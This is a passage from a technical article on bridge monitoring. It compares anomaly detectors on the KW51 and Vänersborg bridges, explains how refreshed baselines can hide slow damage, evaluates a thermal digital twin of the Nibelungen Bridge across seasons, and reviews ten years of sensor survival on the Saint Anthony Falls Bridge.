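where x is the list of measured frequencies, z is the weather, m(z) is the list of predictions for that weather and Σ(z) is the covariance matrix for that weather. With a single frequency, d² is the squared score in the example above. To estimate an entry of Σ(z), they multiply the remainders of two frequencies hour by hour and fit a second function that predicts this product from the weather. The alarm limit is the value that d² exceeded in only 0.1 per cent of the reference hours.

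The team tried five ways of fitting the functions on eight of the 14 frequencies. All five largely removed the build-up of false alarms in cold weather and still detected the strengthening. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, raised its first alarm one to three days before the others. It also produced a small cluster of false alarms in late January 2019 when the team lowered the limit.

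Because the limits are wider in frost, a real change in the bridge in the example has to be three times as large on a cold day as on a mild one to get the same score. The method also needs plenty of data from every kind of weather, and KW51 had few readings below zero. Neumann and colleagues had the same problem on a concrete road bridge near Hamburg, where a team placed bags of sand weighing up to 2,160 kilograms at mid-span to imitate a change in the structure. A model that let temperature and humidity interact raised 65 false alarms before the team placed any sand, against 13 for a simpler model without interactions. This was probably because the weeks before the test brought combinations of temperature and humidity that had been rare or absent in the seven months of training data.

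The method also assumes that the bridge was sound during the reference period. On KW51, that period came before the repair, when the connections were defective, so an alarm trained on data from those months would have treated the defect as normal and flagged the repair.

### One detector on two bridges

Yan reversed the order in a test published in November 2026. The reference state was the repaired KW51 in January 2020, and the detector had to recognise the defective bridge of January 2019 as different. Comparing the same month in both years keeps the detector from telling them apart by temperature. Yan also left out the accelerometers on the arches, because they had data from only one of the two years and the detector could have identified the year by whether those data were present.

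The detector turns one minute of data from one accelerometer into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strongly the bridge vibrates at each frequency from moment to moment. It does not need the bridge's natural frequencies. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among the reference images (810 for KW51). The software then rebuilds each new image from those patterns and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

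Yan reports the result as an AUC, the area under the receiver-operating curve. This curve plots the share of minutes from the changed bridge that the detector flags against the share from the reference bridge that it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold is relaxed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen minute from the changed bridge scores higher than one from the reference bridge. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

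Yan ran the same procedure on the Vänersborg Bridge in Sweden, where a steel member cracked on 9 March 2023, and compared the linear detector with a transformer neural network with 34.3 million parameters.

| | KW51 | Vänersborg |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, linear detector | 0.925 | 0.620 |
| AUC, transformer | 0.905 | 0.517 |
| Changed minutes flagged by the linear detector | 1,963 of 5,550 (35.4%) | 9 of 400 (2.3%) |
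| Reference minutes flagged by the linear detector | 6 of 540 (1.1%) | 31 of 720 (4.3%) |

The large network did not improve detection on either bridge. With the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms on KW51, it flagged 8.7 per cent of the changed minutes, while the linear method flagged 38.5 per cent. Yan's explanation is that the repair moved a few spectral peaks slightly, which a linear method can represent, and that 1,620 training images are few for such a large network.

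At a false alarm rate of 1.1 per cent, six sensors that each produce a result every minute would raise about 96 false alarms a day. When Yan averaged the scores over whole five-minute recordings, the averages for the defective and the repaired bridge no longer overlapped. However, only 49 of the 185 recordings from the defective bridge had an average above the alarm threshold that Yan had set beforehand. A lower threshold would have separated the two groups completely, but Yan could identify it only once the scores from both were known.

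Yan's first version of the detector found neither the repair nor the fracture. The later version has a frequency resolution of 0.05 hertz, which Yan chose because the repair was known to have shifted the frequencies by 0.02 to 0.19 hertz. An owner would not have known the size of the shift in advance. The reference data for KW51 are 90 recordings, taken at six a day over 15 days of one winter, so the test does not show how often the detector would raise false alarms in summer. Yan did measure false alarms on a third bridge, the Chillon viaduct in Switzerland, and found a rate of only 0.6 per cent between 7 and 26 °C. But the training recordings were chosen at random from the same ten or eleven weeks as the test recordings, so the detector was tested in weather it had been trained on, with no frost.

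The detector missed the fracture on the Vänersborg Bridge, flagging a smaller share of minutes after the fracture than before it.

### What the strain gauges recorded at Vänersborg

The Vänersborg Bridge, built between 1914 and 1916, carries a railway over a canal. Its single leaf tilts up to let ships pass, balanced by a counterweight of about 400 tonnes. SecurityWorldMarket's *AI upptäckte allvarlig skada på tågbro* (2023) reports that Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, closed the bridge several times for urgent repairs before having a monitoring system installed in late 2021. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, chose the sensor positions.

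*Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge* (Leander, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) reports that during a bridge opening at 23:45 on 9 March 2023, a crack spread through the bottom flange and part of the web of a member in the truss that holds the counterweight. The monitoring service, run by the firm IoTBridge, raised an alarm. An emergency inspection found the crack, and Trafikverket closed the bridge at once. One of the paper's five authors heads IoTBridge, which has an interest in the story, but inspectors saw the crack and the data are public.

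So an automatic system detected the fracture that Yan's detector missed. The bridge has 16 strain gauges and five accelerometers, and Yan used only the accelerometers. The change was clearest in two strain gauges close to the crack, SG9 and SG10. When a member cracks, the force in it takes another path, so the strain nearby changes each time the bridge opens. Natural frequencies and vibration spectra depend on the stiffness and mass of large parts of the structure, which one partly cracked member hardly changes.

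The accelerometers registered the moment of fracture. Leander and colleagues show that the signal from one of them, A5, jumped between extreme values at the same instant as the signal from SG10. Yan excluded that opening from the test because the aim was to compare the bridge before and after. The accelerometers recorded the lasting difference much less clearly. Yan found it in a few narrow bands between 20 and 85 hertz, under vibration that came mostly from the opening manoeuvre.

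Sensor type is probably not the whole explanation. Bayane, Nyman and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Crack Detection in Bridges Using Monitoring and Machine Learning*, used strain and acceleration data together and first sorted the data into openings, closings and train crossings, so they could compare each event with others of its kind. Their anomaly detector gave high scores during and after the cracking. Yan's detector treated every minute of an opening alike. Separating the effect of the strain gauges from that of the sorting would require running the sorted method on the accelerometer data alone.

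The position of the gauges also mattered. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, calculated failure risk separately from each strain gauge at Vänersborg, leaving out two of the 16 because of anomalies in the data. Readings from the gauges on the main span implied a low risk throughout, unlike those from SG9 and SG10. If the crack had opened in a member without a working gauge nearby, the system might have had little more information than Yan's detector did.

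### How a refreshed baseline absorbs damage

All of these methods compare new readings with a baseline, and over decades someone has to decide when to renew it. Yan's design regularly recalculates the alarm threshold from recent data to follow slow changes in the environment. This reduces false alarms, but the calculation does not distinguish slow environmental change from slow damage. If a bridge deteriorates gradually, its anomaly scores rise, and a threshold based on recent scores rises with them. Yan's data covered too short a period to test this effect.

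In a simple example of the danger, corrosion lowers a bridge's natural frequency, initially 2.500 hertz, by 0.2 per cent of that initial value each year. An alarm sounds when the frequency, corrected for weather, has fallen 1 per cent below the baseline. One copy of the alarm keeps the original baseline, and another resets its baseline each year to the previous year's frequency.

| Year | Frequency (Hz) | Change from frozen baseline | Change from refreshed baseline |
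|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.495 | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 5 | 2.475 | −1.0%, alarm | −0.2% |
| 10 | 2.450 | −2.0% | −0.2% |
| 20 | 2.400 | −4.0% | −0.2% |

The alarm with the frozen baseline goes off after five years, but the one with the refreshed baseline never does. After 20 years the frequency has fallen by 4 per cent, which means stiffness has fallen by about 8 per cent, yet the refreshed alarm still registers a change of only 0.2 per cent. Such an alarm misses any decline slower than its limit divided by the time between refreshes. With a limit of 1 per cent and monthly refreshes, a bridge could lose almost 1 per cent of its frequency every month without setting it off.

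Sudden damage can disappear in the same way if a baseline refresh comes at the wrong time. According to SecurityWorldMarket, the Vänersborg system waits to see whether a change lasts before it informs the bridge manager. That is a sensible guard against false alarms. But if the system also refreshed its baseline on a schedule, a refresh during the waiting period could add readings from the cracked bridge to the new baseline.

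Recalibrating a physics twin also fits the model to the damage, but the damage still shows in the fitted parameters. Each refit lowers the girder's fitted stiffness a little, and anyone who has kept the old values can see the decline. An alarm should therefore track the history of these parameters as well as the mismatch. This is harder with a purely data-driven model. Retraining Yan's detector changes its 810 patterns, and no engineer could identify a loss of stiffness from those changes.

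Never discarding data causes the opposite problem. Li and colleagues estimate the average stress range, the size of the stress swings that make cracks grow, by pooling every measurement so far. Suppose a gauge has recorded 49 openings when a crack raises its average stress range by 10 megapascals. If all openings count equally, the first one after the crack raises the estimate by only 0.2 megapascals, and it takes 49 to raise it by 5. Meanwhile, the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking, because their formula reduces it with every new measurement, even an anomalous one. They acknowledge both weaknesses and suggest a forgetting factor, which gives recent data more weight.

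An estimate of the bridge's present state should forget old data so that it follows the bridge, but the baseline for judging how far the bridge has changed should stay fixed. Using one set of numbers for both causes problems.

Updating an alarm threshold is not always harmful, either. In the same study, the thresholds are limits on the predicted probability of failure, recalculated from a crack-growth model and the costs of closure and collapse. Li and colleagues report that these limits became stricter at Vänersborg as data from the damaged bridge came in. Each recalculation used the next five recordings, which a real operator would not yet have had, so the result is a demonstration in hindsight. Still, their threshold depends on what a failure would cost, and it does not loosen just because the damaged condition has become normal in the data.

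### A frozen baseline and what a repair does to it

The obvious remedy is to run both baselines. The current one, renewed regularly, catches sudden changes with few false alarms, while the frozen one measures the total change since the start. Some operators similarly keep an offline twin beside the online one. In the example above, running both would have caught the slow corrosion and also a sudden fracture large enough to lower the frequency by 1 per cent.

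The frozen baseline will also trigger alarms for changes unrelated to damage. KW51's tracks lie on ballast, which crews add to and replace over the years. The bridge's natural frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of its mass, so 2 per cent more mass lowers the frequency by about 1 per cent, enough to set off the alarm. Amplifier drift can also shift a strain reading enough to set it off. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and after a few harmless ones they may be tempted to reset the baseline without looking for the cause.

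After a repair, the owner has to collect a new baseline. Strengthening KW51's connections permanently moved its frequencies outside the old limits, so an alarm based on those limits would always be on and therefore useless. Collecting a new baseline takes time. KW51's monitoring ended 110 days after the repair was finished, so its record of the repaired bridge includes no spring or summer. During the repair itself, which lasted four and a half months, neither the old baseline nor a new one applied.

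The new baseline also hides any earlier decline that the repair did not fix. In the example of the corroding bridge, contractors might replace some bearings in year four, when the frequency has fallen by 0.8 per cent, just short of the alarm. The new bearings change the frequency, so the owner resets the baseline, and the measured decline starts again from zero although the corrosion continues. The alarm then comes in year nine, when corrosion has lowered the frequency by about 1.8 per cent in total. If the owner repairs the bridge and resets the baseline every four years, the alarm never comes, and the frozen baseline is no better than the refreshed one.

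One way to limit the loss is to measure the bridge shortly before and after the work, in similar weather, and move the old baseline by the difference instead of discarding it. The 0.8 per cent then stays in the record. This works best for short jobs that change one thing. On KW51 the shift ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 per cent depending on the frequency, so each would need its own correction, and the repair may also have changed how the frequencies respond to temperature. An engineer with a physics model can also calculate beforehand how much the repair should shift each frequency. If the measured shift differs clearly from the calculated one, either the repair did not work as planned or the model did not represent the bridge accurately, and the owner should know which before accepting a new baseline.

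Leander and colleagues report that workers have since strengthened the cracked member of the Vänersborg bridge and the matching one on the other side. The force in that part of the truss probably now divides differently between old and new steel, so earlier readings from SG9 and SG10, the two gauges that revealed the crack, are no longer a safe guide to what is normal there. Both gauges need a new baseline, and until they have one, a second crack beside them would be harder to recognise than the first.

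## The Nibelungen Bridge: a twin calibrated on one month and tested over two years

The detectors on KW51 removed the effect of temperature from the measurements. For the Nibelungen Bridge, a road bridge over the Rhine at Worms in Germany, researchers built a twin that predicts the temperature at every point in a cross-section of the concrete. They calibrated it on data from June 2024 and compared its predictions with readings from July 2023 to August 2025, which included two winters.

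### A bridge kept past its planned demolition

*Digital twin technologies for bridge lifecycle management* (Kang, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the Nibelungen Bridge, completed in 1953, as the first prestressed concrete bridge over the Rhine. Its girder has no stirrups, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear, so its shear strength falls short of current codes. Thin concrete cover has let the reinforcement corrode, and the prestressing tendons have corroded too. A renovation from 2010 to 2013 did not improve the shear strength because engineers had no affordable way to do so, and they expected the bridge to last another 15 to 20 years. The plan was to dismantle it in 2025 and replace it by 2028, but the authorities dropped the plan because of the bridge's architectural and cultural importance and now want to extend its life.

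The bridge became a test case for "Hundert plus" (Hundred Plus), a research programme on longer-lasting structures that the German Research Foundation launched in 2022, according to *Extending Structure Life via Intelligent Digitization*. TU Dresden's *Approval of the Structural Health Monitoring System at the Nibelungen Bridge Worms* (2023) reports that the monitoring system passed site acceptance in May 2023 and that its data would go to all 19 of the programme's subprojects. Kang and colleagues report 24 sensors, eight of which measure concrete temperature.

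Engineers need those temperatures to interpret the other readings. When the sun heats the deck, the top of the girder expands more than the bottom and the girder arches upward. Engineers have to subtract this movement before they can identify movement caused by traffic or damage. TU Dresden's *Load tests successfully carried out on the Nibelungen Bridge* (2025) reports that engineers drove four 30-tonne trucks onto the bridge over a few nights in November 2025 and recorded its response. Comparing those readings with a repeat test in July would require a correction for temperature.

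Temperature also controls condensation inside the hollow girder, and moisture drives corrosion. Kang and colleagues calculate the dew point from the air temperature and humidity at one place in the girder and compare it with the concrete temperature there. Water condenses when the concrete is colder than the dew point. By 2025 this had happened only slightly, and on only six days, so they could not yet validate the comparison as an indicator of condensation. The indicator also covers a single point, whereas a thermal twin could in principle estimate the concrete's temperature anywhere in the cross-section.

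### A heat model with three correction factors

Andrés Arcones and colleagues model one vertical slice across the girder. Heat spreads through it according to the equation

∂T/∂t = ∇ · (α∇T)

where T is the temperature and α is the thermal diffusivity, which sets how quickly a change in temperature travels through the concrete. A computer solves the equation on a mesh of 3,654 triangles in steps of 30 minutes.

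The harder part is the surface, where heat enters and leaves. At the top of the deck, the model's heat loss per square metre is

heat loss = c_top × h × (T − T_air) − c_r × a × I

The first term is heat carried off by the air. It grows with the difference between the surface temperature T and the air temperature T_air, and with h, which the model calculates from the wind speed. The second term is heat gained from the sun, where I is the measured solar radiation and a is the share the surface absorbs. The factors c_top and c_r correct these two terms for whatever the model leaves out, and c_ext corrects the exchange with the air on the other outside faces. A factor of 1 means no correction.

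Andrés Arcones and colleagues simplified the model to keep it fast enough for a working twin. They left out the asphalt on the deck, sunlight on the sides of the girder and moving shadows. They took wind speeds from an online weather archive and assumed that the wind always blows straight across the bridge.

Four temperature sensors provide readings to check the predictions against. One is about 15 centimetres below the deck surface, one is in each side wall, and one is in the bottom slab more than five metres below the deck. The manufacturer gives their error as less than 0.1 °C.

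### Two places to put the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation adds the discrepancy δ to the model's output. For the temperature at sensor k and time t it reads

y(t, k) = T(t, k; θ) + δ(t, k) + ε_k

where T is the temperature that the model predicts with parameters θ, and ε_k is the sensor's noise. Andrés Arcones and colleagues instead put the discrepancy inside the model, among its parameters:

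y(t, k) = T(t, k; θ + δ) + ε_k

In the first equation, δ is a number of degrees at one sensor. In the second, it is an uncertainty about a parameter such as c_top, which makes every quantity the model calculates from c_top uncertain too.

One such quantity is the thermal curvature, which measures how strongly uneven temperature bends the girder. No sensor on the bridge measures it directly. Suppose that on a sunny afternoon, raising c_top by 0.1 lowers the predicted temperature at the deck sensor by 0.4 °C and the predicted curvature by 0.6 millionths per metre. If c_top is uncertain by 0.3, the same model runs give an uncertainty of 1.2 °C at the sensor and 1.8 millionths per metre in the curvature. An engineer who had used the first equation would know that the prediction at the deck sensor may be 1.2 °C out, but could not convert this into an uncertainty in curvature, because curvature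 depends on temperatures throughout the slice.

The idea of embedding the discrepancy came from work on chemical and other physical models. Sargsyan, Huan and Najm (2018), in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration*, add that an output correction can break physical laws that the model obeys. They also fitted an exponential growth curve to data from a curve that levels off, ignoring the discrepancy. As they added data, the stated uncertainty shrank towards zero around a curve that still missed many of the points. With embedding, the parameter keeps a spread however much data is added, because the spread represents the model's error as well as the shortage of data.

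Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Model Bias Quantification with Measurement Noise for Bayesian Model Calibration*, tried this on a simulated block of reinforced concrete, where they knew the right answer. The "real" block contained a steel bar, but the model being calibrated assumed plain concrete. They fitted the diffusivity to four simulated temperature sensors, then predicted the total heat passing through the middle of the block over 5,000 minutes. The true value was 91,338 joules. Without a discrepancy term, the prediction was wrong by more than 10,000 joules and had almost no stated uncertainty. The embedded versions predicted about 82,400 joules on average, still about 9,000 too low, but their stated range included the true value. Embedding therefore improved the estimate only a little and mainly gave it a realistic margin of error. It worked because the missing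 steel and the varying outside temperature affected the heat flow much as they had affected the temperatures used for calibration.

Pernot (2016), in *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy*, raises a serious objection. If all the error goes into one parameter θ, the uncertainty of a prediction M under conditions x is roughly

u(x) = |∂M/∂θ| × u_θ

where u_θ is the uncertainty of the parameter. The margin is wide where the model is sensitive to θ and narrow where it is not, and neither need match where the model is actually wrong. Pernot's examples come from chemistry. Chemists often multiply calculated molecular vibration frequencies by a scaling factor, and if that factor carries all the error, the margin grows in proportion to the frequency, whatever the real errors look like. On the bridge, c_top multiplies the difference between surface and air temperature. When the two are nearly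 equal, changing c_top has almost no immediate effect, so it adds little to the margin even if the model is badly wrong for some other reason.

### Calibrating in three steps

The calibration data run from 15 May to 30 June 2024. Andrés Arcones and colleagues had to guess the initial temperature inside the concrete, so they discarded the first 800 half-hour steps, after which the guess no longer mattered. That left 1,409 readings per sensor. Errors half an hour apart are almost identical, so sampling more often would add little information. The team estimates that the 1,409 readings contain only as much information as 9 to 77 independent ones, depending on the sensor and the model.

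The calibration began with the sensor positions, because they affect the predictions more than any other parameter. The model's simplified outline does not exactly match the real girder, so this step had to find the depth in the model that best corresponds to each sensor. It also fitted the diffusivity, and held all three correction factors at 1.

The team then calibrated the correction factors. They described c_top and c_ext each by a probability distribution with an adjustable median and spread, and c_r by a single number. For each trial setting, they ran the model with 25 combinations of c_top and c_ext and calculated the mean and variance of the predicted temperatures. The optimiser searched for the setting that made the June readings most probable.

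Finally, they fixed everything else and fitted the noise at each sensor, which could not go below the manufacturer's 0.1 °C. The total variance of a prediction is then

total variance = variance from the embedded factors + noise variance

The first part changes with the weather and carries over to other quantities, while the second is constant and specific to one sensor. Fitting everything at once would have been risky, because the fitted sensor depths could have compensated for errors in the heat exchange, and the optimiser might have failed to separate noise from uncertainty in the factors.

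For comparison, Andrés Arcones and colleagues calibrated two simpler models from the same data and sensor positions. The uncorrected model keeps all three factors at 1 and treats all remaining error as noise. The fixed-correction model fits a single value for each factor, with no spread, and then fits the noise. At the deck top, the noise was 1.25 °C in the uncorrected model, 0.82 °C in the fixed-correction model and 0.28 °C in the embedded one.

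### Coverage inside and outside the calibration month

If a twin states 90 per cent intervals, its coverage, the share of readings that fall inside them, should be about 0.90. To check a reading, an engineer divides its error by the standard deviation that the twin stated for that moment:

z = (measured − predicted) ÷ stated standard deviation

For a normal distribution, the reading lies inside the 90 per cent interval if z is between −1.645 and 1.645. Coverage well below 0.90 means the twin's interval is too narrow, and coverage well above 0.90 means it is wider than it needs to be.

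A twin could score 0.90 on coverage by always predicting the yearly average, with an interval wide enough to contain nine-tenths of the year's temperatures, but it would be useless for predicting the temperature on any particular day. Andrés Arcones and colleagues therefore also report the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises both wrong predictions and needlessly wide intervals. CRPS is measured in degrees, and lower is better. For a prediction with no stated uncertainty, it equals the size of the error.

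| Period | Model | Deck top: coverage | Deck top: CRPS (°C) | Other three sensors: coverage | Other three sensors: CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (calibration) | Uncorrected | 0.91 | 0.697 | 0.91 | 0.169 |
| | Fixed corrections | 0.89 | 0.464 | 0.91 | 0.167 |
| | Embedded | 0.90 | 0.472 | 0.95 | 0.189 |
| July 2023 to August 2025 | Uncorrected | 0.78 | 1.042 | 0.60 | 0.347 |
| | Fixed corrections | 0.40 | 1.429 | 0.57 | 0.359 |
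| | Embedded | 0.37 | 1.382 | 0.82 | 0.341 |
| Winters only | Uncorrected | 0.72 | 1.234 | 0.39 | 0.497 |
| | Fixed corrections | 0.23 | 1.675 | 0.34 | 0.519 |
| | Embedded | 0.02 | 1.791 | 0.72 | 0.453 |
| Summers only | Uncorrected | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.79 | 0.222 |
| | Fixed corrections | 0.64 | 1.046 | 0.78 | 0.224 |
| | Embedded | 0.76 | 0.892 | 0.93 | 0.233 |

In June all three models had nearly perfect coverage at the deck top, and the fixed-correction model had the lowest CRPS in both groups of sensors. An owner who checked the models only against that month would have preferred it, although it had the highest CRPS in both groups over the whole period.

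At the deck top, the embedded model's 90 per cent intervals contained 90 per cent of readings in June, but only 37 per cent overall and 2 per cent in winter. The uncorrected model, the simplest of the three, had intervals that contained 78 per cent of readings overall and 72 per cent in winter.

At the other three sensors the embedded model did best, with overall coverage of 0.82 against 0.60 for the uncorrected model. Its coverage was still short of 0.90, and in winter it was 0.72. The two models' overall CRPS values were almost equal (0.341 and 0.347), so the embedded model's advantage was mostly its more realistic uncertainty estimates. In summer its CRPS was slightly worse than the uncorrected model's because its intervals were too wide.

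The test used measured temperatures and solar radiation as inputs, so weather forecast errors did not affect the results. The evaluation period also includes June 2024, the calibration month, which slightly improves the scores of all three models.

### How a June correction failed in winter

In June the uncorrected model was 0.7 °C too cold at the deck top. Calibration removed this error by roughly halving heat exchange with the air (the median of c_top is 0.45) and reducing the heat from the sun (c_r is 0.71). A lower c_top makes some physical sense, because the model omits the asphalt, which insulates the concrete. Together the two factors warm the modelled deck by a similar amount in every month.

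But the model's original error changes with the season. Over the evaluation period, the uncorrected model was on average 1.1 °C too warm at the deck top, so a correction that warmed it further increased the error. Outside June, the embedded model was too warm by 1.6 °C on average and by 2.0 °C in winter. Andrés Arcones and colleagues suggest that frost, snow, evaporation and condensation may explain the larger winter errors. The model also omits long-wave radiation, through which a deck loses heat to a clear night sky, and this may contribute to the error.

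An error of 2 °C would matter less if the interval were wide enough to include it. The uncorrected model's noise term absorbed all of its June error, so its 90 per cent interval extends 2.05 °C either side of the prediction all year. That interval included most winter readings, partly because the model was less biased and partly because the interval was wide. The fixed-correction model's interval extends 1.35 °C either side. The embedded model's noise accounts for only 0.47 °C, and the rest of its interval depends on the spread of c_top.

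That spread was small because the June error at the deck top was nearly constant, so a fixed combination of c_top and c_r could remove it, leaving little variation for the spread to represent. In winter, weak sun leaves the deck closer to air temperature, so even this small spread probably had less effect than in June, which is the problem Pernot describes. At the side walls and bottom slab, by contrast, the error varied within June, most likely because the sun reaches the south side at some hours and the model does not include this sunlight. No fixed correction could remove that error, so the calibration gave c_ext a very wide spread, and the resulting intervals remained useful in other seasons.

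In earlier tests on simulated data, Andrés Arcones and colleagues added a constant offset that their model could not reproduce, and the fitted parameter moved away from its true value to compensate. The fitting criterion they later used on the bridge was among those most affected. However, a different criterion would probably not have fixed the predictions for the deck top, because the fixed-correction model, which has no embedding, had a similar winter error.

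At the deck top, the gap between the embedded model's predicted and actual errors grew in both winters and shrank again in spring, which suggests a seasonal error. An engineer watching the twin during its first winter could not yet have seen this pattern.

### The curvature that no sensor measures

Andrés Arcones and colleagues then used the embedded model for its main purpose, predicting a quantity that no sensor measures. They calculated the thermal curvature in June 2024 in two ways. The simple estimate divides the temperature difference between the deck and bottom sensors by the distance between them and multiplies by concrete's expansion coefficient. The twin's estimate uses the predicted temperature over the whole slice. It was smaller than the simple estimate 71 per cent of the time, and 1.1 millionths per metre smaller on average over the month. The simple estimate was within one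 standard deviation of the twin's estimate 80 per cent of the time.

The two calculations roughly agree in June, but this does not test whether either is right, because nobody measured the curvature. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) calls for a separate assessment in such cases. After calibrating a model and checking it against observations, an engineer has to ask whether those checks were adequate for the quantity to be predicted.

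For winter curvature, the deck-top results suggest that they were not. In the simple formula, a deck temperature that is 2 °C too high raises the curvature by about 3 millionths per metre, nearly three times the average difference between the two June estimates. In a simply supported span of 100 metres, that would produce a false movement of almost 4 millimetres at the middle. If an engineer subtracted this movement from a measured deflection, the error could look like a real change in the bridge or hide one, and the twin's stated uncertainty would probably be too small to alert the engineer.

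### Parameters at the edge of their range

Two fitted values ended at the limits the researchers had set. The diffusivity fell to its minimum of 0.8 square millimetres per second, and the calibration placed the south sensor at the face of its wall, 20 centimetres from its planned position. A fitted value stops at a limit when values beyond it would fit the data better, so it reflects the chosen range as much as the bridge. Andrés Arcones and colleagues warn against using this diffusivity for other predictions.

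Depth and diffusivity are also hard to tell apart. In a thick slab that warms and cools at its surface, the size of a temperature wave at depth d is proportional to

exp(−d × √(ω ÷ 2α))

where ω is the frequency of the wave, such as one cycle per day. The delay of the wave depends on the same combination of d and α. A sensor 15 centimetres deep in concrete with a diffusivity of 0.8 would therefore record the same daily wave as one 18.75 centimetres deep in concrete with a diffusivity of 1.25. If the model omits something that alters the wave, the optimiser can adjust either value to compensate. This happened in the simulated block, where the fitted diffusivity was about a third higher than that of the concrete because it had to account for the steel.

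The factor c_ext lost its physical meaning in a different way. Its median is 1.67, but its distribution is so wide that its mean is 21, which would imply 21 times the heat exchange that the standard formula predicts. Such values are possible in the model because even very strong heat exchange can only bring a surface to the temperature of the air. Andrés Arcones and colleagues therefore treat c_ext as a parameter that absorbs the model's errors.

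This limits how the owner can use the twin to follow ageing. The history of fitted parameters can reveal slow damage that a refreshed baseline would hide, but only if the parameters respond to changes in the bridge. A fitted diffusivity already at its minimum would not change if the concrete's real diffusivity fell. A change in c_top might come from new asphalt, a wet summer or a drifting radiation sensor.

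### What several seasons of data would cure

Andrés Arcones and colleagues repeated the calibration on periods of between one week and two months. The spreads for c_top and c_ext were fairly stable, apart from one period in which c_ext reached its limit. All these periods began between 31 May and 21 June 2024, so these repeats show that the result does not depend on which weeks in early summer were used, but they could not have revealed the winter error.

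A full year of data would have revealed the problem. No single correction can raise the predicted deck temperature in June and lower it in January, so the calibration would have had to assign part of the error to the spread or the noise. The intervals would then have been wider and winter coverage almost certainly better, but the predictions would still have been too warm in one season and too cold in another. Making them more accurate requires either adding the missing physics or using a correction that changes with the season. Andrés Arcones and colleagues propose a seasonal correction as an option but expect time-varying parameters to be harder to identify. They also suggest giving c_r a spread linked to that of c_top, so that the two can vary together.

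The same group had earlier tried letting an output correction depend on variables that the model does not use. *Model Bias Identification for Bayesian Calibration of Stochastic Digital Twins of Bridges*, a summary by BAM, the German federal institute for materials research, gives the example of a structural model that ignores temperature but has a correction that varies with it. Such a correction could follow the seasons, but it still applies only to the output on which it was fitted.

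More seasons of data would not separate sensor depth from diffusivity in the simple case above, because the yearly temperature wave depends on the same combination of the two as the daily one. The data would also describe the bridge only as it was during those seasons. If contractors resurfaced the road with a thicker or paler layer, c_top and c_r would be out of date, and the owner would need another year of data to recalibrate them over a full cycle. If the bridge aged noticeably during a long calibration, the fitted values would partly reflect that ageing. Andrés Arcones and colleagues say that distinguishing physical change from model error and failing sensors is a critical challenge for twins that update continuously.

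A failing sensor also ended the test. The instrument that measures solar radiation has been faulty since September 2025, little more than two years after the monitoring system passed acceptance. The model uses its readings as an input, so without them the twin's predictions at all four temperature sensors are unreliable, even if those sensors still work. The owner could replace the instrument or take solar radiation from a weather service, as the team already does for wind. But the calibration fitted c_r to the old instrument's readings, including any bias in them, so the twin would need recalibrating before anyone could rely on it.

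## The Saint Anthony Falls Bridge: ten years of sensors in a concrete bridge

At Worms, one faulty radiation instrument made a twin's predictions unreliable. The Saint Anthony Falls Bridge in Minneapolis provides a much longer record of what happens to sensors in service. It opened in September 2008 with more than 500 sensors, replacing the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi, which collapsed on 1 August 2007. The University of Minnesota's *Monitoring system provides decade of data from I-35W bridge* describes the monitoring system as one of the longest-lived in the country. The bridge has a design life of 100 years, according to the University of Minnesota's *I-35W 'smart' bridge stands the tests of time*.

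The replacement is two bridges side by side, one for each direction of traffic. Like the Z24, both are hollow concrete girders with steel tendons that hold them in compression. The university's researchers used the measurements to calibrate a finite element model and adjust its long-term forecasts, so they needed much the same data as a digital twin would.

Brown, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Ten-Year Review of Monitoring System on I-35W Saint Anthony Falls Bridge*, describe how each type of sensor fared:

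| Sensor | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating-wire strain gauges in the girders | 148 | 14 failed during installation; 9 working substitutes |
| Vibrating-wire strain gauges in a pier and its foundations | 50 | Useful mainly during construction |
| Thermistors (thermometers in the concrete) | 48 | 4 failed during installation |
| Resistive strain gauges | 24 | 6 never connected; the rest drifted |
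| Accelerometers | 26 | All worked at first; some later gave false jumps and bursts |
| Linear potentiometers at the expansion joints | 12 | 14 replacements |
| Fibre-optic strain gauges | 12 | Good data with many gaps |
| Corrosion sensors | 8 | Never usable; no data since May 2012 |

These add up to 328. The total passes 500 if one also counts the thermometer inside each of the 198 vibrating-wire gauges.

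A vibrating-wire gauge contains a taut steel wire, which vibrates at a higher pitch when the concrete around it stretches. The linear potentiometers measure how far the end of the girder moves at each expansion joint. The corrosion sensors came without a manual, and neither the researchers nor the supplier could explain what the readings meant.

### What 90 per cent survival means

Brown and colleagues put the sensors' survival rate at about 90 per cent over ten years, which they consider significant because so many of the sensors are inside the concrete. They don't explain how they counted. The potentiometers and corrosion sensors did far worse, but the girder gauges and thermistors match the figure closely. Of the 148 girder gauges, 134 (90.5 per cent) survived installation and the pouring of the concrete, as did 44 of the 48 thermistors (91.7 per cent). The condition of both groups has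 stayed mostly the same since, so most of these losses happened during construction.

The potentiometers, by contrast, were all accessible, and nine of their twelve positions needed at least one replacement or repair, according to the review's maintenance log. Lightning was thought to be the most likely cause. After one outage that began in May 2012, eight of the twelve were no longer returning data.

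As an illustration, suppose that 90 per cent of sensors survive each decade and nobody replaces the others. The share still working after t years is then

share working = 0.9^(t ÷ 10)

On this basis, 59 per cent of sensors would still be working after 50 years and 35 per cent after 100. Checking one sensor against another requires both to work. If sensors failed independently, both would still be working in 35 per cent of pairs after 50 years and in 12 per cent after 100. Lightning makes failures less independent, because one strike can disable several sensors.

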